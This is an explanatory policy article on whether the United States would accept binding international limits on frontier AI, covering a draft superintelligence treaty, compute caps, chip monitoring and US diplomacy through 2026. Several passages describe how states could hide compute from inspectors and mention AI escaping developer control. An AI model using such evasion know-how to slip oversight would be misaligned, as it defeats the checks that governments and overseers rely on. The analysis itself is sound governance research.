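# US willingness to accept binding multilateral constraints on frontier AI

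## What binding limits on frontier AI are, and what counts as willingness

A binding limit on frontier AI would be a rule that states oblige one another to follow under international law and that restricts what developers of the most capable AI systems may build. No such limit was in force in December 2026. Researchers have drafted several, and some governments have called for parts of them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through the chips it runs on, describes the international proposals as still at the concept or early negotiation stage.

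### Frontier AI and the two meanings of superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model, unlike a chess program, can write software, draft a contract and do mathematics. A system at the frontier in 2024 was far behind it by 2026, so any treaty that defines the frontier by a number will have to revise that number. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, also uses the word, in a section on the secure deployment of "frontier models".

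Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, but there is no agreed test for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely check whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

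Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used the same word for something much broader. An executive order of 29 September, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order borrows its definition from the existing statute on AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set, which would take in a spam filter. (The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may change again.)

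US sources use "superintelligence" in two senses, which causes confusion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, by which he means AI in general. A few lines away, it reports a call from Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, to ban artificial superintelligence, by which she means systems beyond human ability. In US documents from after September 2026, it is safest to read "SI" as AI in general unless the context clearly rules that out.

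### Binding or political, bilateral or multilateral

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the test is whether states concluded the agreement and whether international law governs it. The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US law than in international law, according to The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute. US law reserves it for agreements that go through the Senate, while international law also includes executive agreements, which presidents conclude by other routes, and gives them the same status.

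A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, is a promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. No police force enforces either political commitments or binding agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that great powers would keep even a binding AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, unless they had built some way to switch off each other's chips. A binding agreement does, however, add default legal rules, including rules on withdrawal. A government can abandon a summit declaration at any time, but under the Vienna Convention it generally may not withdraw from a binding agreement that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

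Binding arms control agreements can be bilateral, like the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, or multilateral, with three or more parties, like the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191. The recent agreements on frontier AI are all political rather than legally binding. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as voluntary measures, not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement. A few days earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. They wanted mandatory testing, incident reports between governments and possibly a UN body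 to verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that neither the United States nor China signed.

### Why the United States and China would form the core

American participation matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for most frontier training runs, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Washington also controls which advanced American chips China may buy, and VOA reports that it allows some sales under licence. An American refusal comes close to a veto, because an agreement without those companies and chips would leave most of the frontier unregulated.

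Any agreement also needs China, because it is closest behind the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In July 2026, Finke assumed an American lead of about seven months. If both countries stopped and no one else did, Scher and colleagues thought the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A pact between the two countries would therefore provide some time, but a long halt would need almost every country. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers together could persuade most other states to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and holding sanctions in reserve.

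Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a country with enough confidence that its rival is also constrained. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this condition with two rivals who may enter a pause voluntarily, pay to monitor each other and advance in secret. The pause can hold as long as each country's gain from cooperating at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to make secret cheating unattractive. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is supportable only through month 18.9. That number depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the mechanism looks sound, and it implies that monitoring that is adequate when an agreement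 is signed may no longer be adequate two years later.

Some would rather not wait for the United States and China. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law paper about building AI agents that obey treaties, mentions that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on certain standards. This would give them leverage over products sold in Germany or India, but much less over a model that a company trains in the United States and keeps for its own research.

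### Six constraints in order of strength

Proposals differ enormously in what they ask. They can be ranked by how much freedom a government gives up over what its own companies build. From weakest to strongest:

1. An incident hotline. Governments tell each other when an AI system causes, or threatens to cause, serious harm across borders. Developers build what they like.
2. Shared testing standards. Governments agree on how to test models for dangerous behaviour, for instance on how to run "red teams", groups who try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a May analysis, compared this to crash-testing cars, with the awkward difference that AI models go on changing after release. Standards alone do not stop a company from selling a model that does badly.
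3. Mandatory reporting. Companies must disclose serious incidents, dangerous capabilities or large training runs to their governments, which pass agreed parts on to the other parties. The country gives up some secrecy.
4. Licensing under common rules. A developer needs permission to train or release a model, and the parties have settled the criteria together. China already has mandatory registration and testing of models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described in July, but those are national rules that Beijing can rewrite without asking anyone.
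5. Limits on computing power. No one may train a model with more than a set amount of computation, however good the reasons. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists what has to come with the limit: states move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips go only there, and accept international verification. Companies may still run the models they already have.
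6. A ban on superintelligence. States forbid the goal itself and, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, the research that leads towards it.

Only licensing, compute limits and a ban are limits in the strict sense. Hotlines and reporting change what governments know, and testing standards change what they can measure.

The constraints need not be adopted in this order. Before setting up a hotline, both governments would need domestic systems that make big AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, according to Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. So even the weakest international constraint depends on mandatory reporting at home. According to the Tribune, the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both governments knew what a nuclear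 incident looked like, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

A ban on superintelligence ranks as the strongest constraint only if it includes a compute limit and adds to it. A bare promise never to build superintelligence, with no thresholds and no inspectors, would barely constrain a country today. Finke notes that a cap on training computation does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving models under the cap. The restrictions on research are meant to address this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals rely on verification tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for the job, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run kept to the rules.

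A constraint's strength is separate from whether it is binding. Two presidents could make a non-binding promise to cap computing power, or sign a binding treaty that only sets up a hotline. A government that accepts a hotline has therefore not shown that it would accept a cap. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from joint declarations and secure channels, through advance notice of training runs, to a training ban, but they call it hypothetical.

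### Joining, complying and staying

A state joins an agreement when it consents to be bound. It complies when its conduct, and that of the companies under its control, matches the obligations. It stays when it remains a party although it could leave. A state can easily do some of these without the others, though people tend to call all three "willingness".

Suppose thirty countries conclude a Compute Ceiling Agreement. Each party forbids training runs above a fixed size, declares its large data centres and admits foreign inspectors. Any party may leave on a year's notice.

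Country A joins the agreement but does nothing to carry it out. Its parliament never passes the law that would require companies to declare their data centres, two companies train models well above the ceiling, and after the next election the new government gives notice that it will withdraw.

Country B never signs, because its legislators will not accept foreign inspectors. But its own law happens to set the same ceiling and its companies obey it, so the country complies with rules that do not bind it. Taiwan does something similar with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

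Country C is the odd case. An earlier government joined. The present one would never have done so, and it looks away while its companies break the ceiling, but it keeps its seat because members who leave lose access to the other parties' chips. It stays without any willingness to join or comply. (Someone must have joined once for there to be anything to stay in. It need not have been anyone now in office.)

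The three countries pose different dangers to the other parties. The others can see from the start that Country B is outside the agreement and plan for it. Country C may deceive them for years, and Country A could leave just when they have let their own programmes run down.

### What officials say, what they sign and what the system can deliver

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times published Reuters' report of the remarks as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent's remarks are therefore one official's account of what two leaders told each other, which is some evidence of an agreement but would be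 weak if either leader later disputed it.

The September dialogue and incident channel have a firmer basis because both sides put them in writing, although their wording differs. The dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and an "AI Dialogue" in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A signature on a single binding text would be stronger evidence of willingness than either document. Hostile statements call for as much caution as friendly ones, because Trump's government agreed to the incident channel despite his rejection of "globalist regulation".

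A president can sign a treaty and still fail to deliver on it, because the Senate may not approve it or Congress may not pass the laws it needs. Even the mildest commitments face this problem. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* observes that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so Washington may lack the information that an incident channel is meant to carry. It adds that the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar weakness in both capitals, where the people who know how to evaluate models often lack the authority to act on what they find.

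Some of that reflects a lack of capability rather than unwillingness. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes states' willingness to make and trust commitments from their capability to do so, and suggests that capability may be easier to change. Congress could fund a testing agency or pass a reporting law within a year or so, but neither would help much if the president did not want an agreement.

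## What the proposed agreements would require of the United States

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to specify what a binding limit on frontier AI would involve. Its fifteen articles include a cap on training and a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues call most of the numbers best guesses, but the duties are specific enough to show what would change in the United States.

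### A council of two

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, an agency that would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

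*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council that made most decisions by majority vote, so other countries could have outvoted the United States. The newer design removes that risk and is probably easier for Washington to accept. It still creates a domestic problem, because Congress would have to either let an American regulator adopt revised limits as the agency issues them or pass a new law each time.

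### Training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

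Many existing models exceed the proposed ceiling on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore keep selling their current models but could not train bigger successors. They could not improve their current models much either, because the draft caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. The agency could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

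The United States would need a law banning large training runs and the power to make private companies show their code and data to Chinese officials. Many companies would surely resist this disclosure more than the cap on training.

### Chips and data centres

The draft measures computing capacity against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The government would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. After that, it would have to update the register every 90 days and ask for the agency's approval before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would still count until officials certified their destruction.

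Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but a university or start-up with a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

The parties would monitor activity inside the data centres using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They might also install devices that let the council switch chips off remotely. If officials could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to power them down. The rules would also cover military and intelligence data centres, although foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them.

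Factories that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap annual production. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, would need authorisation for each sale and would normally not get it for customers outside the coalition.

### Research

The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would decide which of this research governments would monitor and which they would forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research.

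Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Under the proposed agreement, a new or expanded federal agency would stay in contact with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden areas and would punish violations. Both American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers.

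The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, writes it down. Courts have never settled whether that is compatible with the First Amendment. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. An AI version would cover knowledge that thousands of people in private companies already have, so it would be harder to defend and much harder to enforce.

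### Enforcement

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council needs consensus for this, and the clause makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Washington could block a visit to a site in Nevada, and Beijing could do the same in Guizhou. (In the earlier text a majority was enough.)

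Under the article on "protective actions", a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The United States would accept in advance that China might attack an American data centre under the agreement's terms. Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think deterrence depends on it, and they note that similar agreements often leave it unstated. A party could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

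### Weaker designs

Incident notification, the least demanding design, could copy the channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would likely focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Some American AI companies already have to report safety problems to state governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a California law that gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law that gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Congress could base a federal reporting requirement on those laws without restricting what companies develop.

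Common testing before release would go further by requiring companies to give testers early access to their models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines two practical problems with this. The other country must know that the model it tests is the one the company will use, and the company must not lose its secrets during testing. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help with both problems, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a capable government.

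A conditional pause would stop development only when risk passes an agreed level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several versions. In one, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, an international laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could proceed until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. A conditional pause is attractive to a government that doubts the danger, because the government gives up little until the danger appears. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so most designs instead set thresholds in FLOP, the number of calculations used in training.

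The proposals set very different thresholds for training compute, which Koopmanschap and Barten collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a "pause button", would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and ban training only above 10^27, a thousand times the limit in the Scher draft.

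| Design | What American companies would do | What foreign officials would see | New federal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Report serious accidents to Washington | Reports that meet an agreed threshold | A national reporting duty |
| Common pre-release testing | Submit models before release | Test results, and perhaps the model under secure conditions | Compulsory testing, and delay of a release if a failed test is to matter |
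| Conditional pause (Cass-Beggs version) | Leave riskier models to a joint laboratory and stop at the upper level | The laboratory's work, and evidence that companies stayed below the levels | Power to halt private development |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop training above 10^24 FLOP, register clusters above 16 H100s, end forbidden research | Data centres, training code and data, and researchers | A training ban, compulsory registration and relocation of chips, penalties for research |

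### How each side could check the other

To enforce a cap on computing power, the parties must monitor known chips, track new chips from the factory, and find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A register of existing chips would have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

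Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research first. However, visits take a lot of labour, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. The United States could practise inspections on the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspections and a newer idea, short-notice requests that a buyer send chips back.

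Counting chips does not show what they compute. One check is to repeat part of a company's declared work on a computer that both sides trust, but no such computer exists yet. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how fast data can move between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so this limit would let a data centre run existing models but make it very inefficient at training new ones. The limit would require only small changes to existing technology. A tamper-proof monitoring processor beside each chip would be more flexible, and they estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

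Satellites need nobody's permission. They reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is far too big for the building. Below that size they become unreliable. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help if the utility cooperates, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power day and night. If a government hides a site deliberately, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s or even 100,000, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. (Their 10,000 figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.)

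These sizes matter because the cap is so low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and the container of 100 would take about four months. They deliberately set the limit below the level that worried them, so a run of that size would probably not be dangerous with 2025 methods, but it would be a violation that satellites could easily miss. They also expect registering the smallest clusters to take until the second year, although their draft allows 120 days.

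Forbidden research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at the frontier, and those experiments leave more traces.

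Of the 28 methods that Scher lists, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best against secret projects, and governments could start both soon. Interviews are also ready to use, but they depend on people telling the truth, and polygraphs don't reliably detect lies. All of these methods depend on a project having human researchers who might talk or leave a trail. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. A secret project would then need little more than chips, and Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban.

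### Doubts about the draft, and progress in software

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their draft agreement. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They question whether the draft is too permissive to work, because it leaves AI chips in existence, and a country that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. They think the plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but are less sure it would work if they adopted it later.

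Critics' more basic objection to compute limits is that software progress continues under any cap. Estimates in *The Closing Window* suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Training that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in a little over four years at the low rate, or in less than 14 months at the high rate. A project that satellites can see today would then fit in a shipping container.

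Developers can also give a finished model more computing time on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole because a model can reach frontier abilities this way without extra training. Rules based on detecting heavy computing use when a model runs would close this loophole only temporarily, because efficiency gains also reduce the computing power needed to run models. Once a dangerous model exists, a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. *The Closing Window* notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

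*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale, with frontier developers gaining far more from new methods than small ones. If so, a cap on computing power would also slow software progress, and the most alarming extrapolations overestimate how fast developers confined to small clusters could advance. The finding concerns the initial training of language models, so it is less reassuring about gains from running models for longer.

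The critics are right that a fixed threshold will not last, but the agency that Scher and colleagues propose could lower its threshold, and they already mention 8 H100s as a possible new limit for unmonitored clusters. They would not lower it far enough to cover home computers, which they think it would be wrong to monitor. The agreement would therefore come to depend on the research ban, the duty that is hardest to verify and that American courts would be most likely to question.

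## What US governments have said and signed on AI

The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, and President Biden left office without ratifying it. The other AI commitments the US has accepted since 2023 are political, not legally binding. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has refused several commitments of this kind while opening its own talks on AI with China.

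### What the Biden administration accepted

In November 2023 the United States, 27 other countries including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together on the risks but set no limits and took on no legal duties.

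Biden's diplomats also worked through the United Nations. In March 2024 they led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it and none voted against it. Britain thanked the United States for the resolution that December in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The resolution was a recommendation, so it too was a political commitment. The 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States wrote and invited other countries to endorse, was also a political commitment.

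The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it. The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention exempts national security and, as American negotiators had urged, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It contains no threshold for computing power and no licensing scheme, so even if the United States had ratified it, OpenAI could have kept training any model it wanted. The Trump administration has since said nothing to suggest that it will ratify the convention.

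The talks with China produced fewer written agreements. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal dialogue on AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different aims. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while the Chinese saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, as they had once used climate talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest.

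The main result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new round of talks in 2026. It concerns the two governments' use of their own weapons and places no requirements on AI developers. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed in January 2025.

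The Biden administration signed far more than its successor has, but it accepted no limit on what American companies may build. The two administrations differ mainly over political commitments.

### Refusals from Paris to Delhi

The change was visible within weeks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The statement had no legal force and the summit was not a UN meeting, which matters for interpreting the refusal.

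Seven months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, took the same position at the UN Security Council. According to the machine transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He listed "so-called existential risk" among ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. He also asked for "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and offered American technology to allies through "dealmaking and diplomacy". He conceded that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise countries, but he offered American law as the remedy. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes the change of tone from earlier American statements to the Council.

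At that meeting China supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. Russia objected to discussing AI in the Security Council, where it thinks Western states have too many seats, but it also wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate the work. Great powers' usual resistance to being regulated therefore does not fully explain the American position.

The Trump administration did not oppose every use of multilateral rules. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding multilateral treaty, with the help of an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. That plan would have used AI to help enforce a weapons treaty without placing limits on AI itself.

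In November 2025 the United States was one of only five countries to vote against a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reviews and reports on evidence but cannot regulate anyone, so a government that objected only to binding limits could have chosen not to oppose the appointments.

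Also in February 2026, 85 countries attended a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the third in a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. About 35 of them endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the results of both earlier conferences, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

The fullest statement of the American position came two weeks later at a summit in Delhi. In Kratsios's *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

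1. AI should serve the needs of particular peoples, so the rules for it must be local.
2. International bodies that concentrate on speculative risks spread fear. (Kratsios names the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one of them.)
3. Fear leads to central control, which protects established companies, holds back poor countries and could itself make tyranny easier. Kratsios's warning example is nuclear power, which the world left largely unused for decades.
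4. Governments should therefore reject global governance, and build what he calls AI sovereignty by buying the best technology available and running it within their own borders.

The first step of the argument is the weak one. A rule about hiring software in Ohio can reasonably be local, but an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, may harm people in countries that had no say in how the developer tested it. Kratsios does not discuss that case in his speech. He also treats international rules as a choice between empty symbolism and a loss of self-determination, though a country that negotiates and agrees to a treaty is exercising self-determination.

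Kratsios spent most of the speech on a sales pitch, offering loans from American development agencies, a programme to fit foreign companies into American systems, an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, and Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills. He hoped these offers would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". When the summit ended, the United States joined dozens of other countries, including China, in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, a set of voluntary promises that focused more on access and economic growth than on danger. The United States was willing to endorse a multilateral text that suited it, even in a week when its envoy "totally" rejected global governance.

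### Pax Silica

The United States has also written its own multilateral declaration, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to bring friendly countries together around the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. India joined during the Delhi summit, where it also signed a bilateral "AI Opportunity Partnership" with the United States. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes the partnership's pledge of an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship".

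Pax Silica is a political commitment meant to produce more AI with suppliers that Washington trusts, and it sets no limits. Still, it is evidence that the Trump administration is willing to work with groups of countries. It also gives the United States a standing forum with several of the countries whose chip factories a cap on computing power would have to cover. A later president could use those relationships to pursue such a cap, though nobody in the present administration has proposed doing so.

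### Two days at the United Nations in September 2026

On 22 September 2026, shortly after a group of national leaders called for binding safety measures, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In defending this position, he promised not to stifle AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also said whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he dismissed warnings about AI by comparing people who fear it to people who fear global warming.

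These reasons have different implications for a treaty. A president who worries mainly about losing to China might accept a limit that verifiably held China back as well, but one who thinks the danger is imaginary has no motive to accept any limit. Trump gave both reasons in one speech. He also acknowledged that the technology "brings challenges" and said that the Justice Department would watch it, so he does not seem to regard it as harmless.

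Kratsios spoke to the Security Council the next day, at a meeting where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation on safety. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance". Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that American safety measures left no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures". (Both he and Trump used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.) He was rejecting both a pause and new constraints from the UN or similar bodies. His objection to a pause would apply equally to one that Washington negotiated with Beijing alone.

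He would accept narrower cooperation that focused on sharing best practices, and wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, France asked for an international framework to regulate AI, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency arrangements.

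### The dialogue and the incident channel

Two days after Trump's speech, Xi arrived at the White House. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported in July that the two presidents had discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, the first on the subject under Trump. Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. American politicians tend to say roughly the reverse about China.

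Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, whereas in 2024 the White House's National Security Council and the State Department had led it. Bessent also negotiates with China over trade, including tariffs. His leadership gives the AI talks a senior sponsor, which the Geneva channel lacked, but probably also exposes them to any trade dispute.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel during the preparatory meetings. Trump lowered expectations, writing on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious, saying at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

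Each government then published its account of the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both accounts, each of which describes the whole arrangement in three sentences. Both governments wrote that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, but they differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange (the Americans wrote "by" November, the Chinese "in" November). The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "SI", but the Chinese wording does not confirm this.

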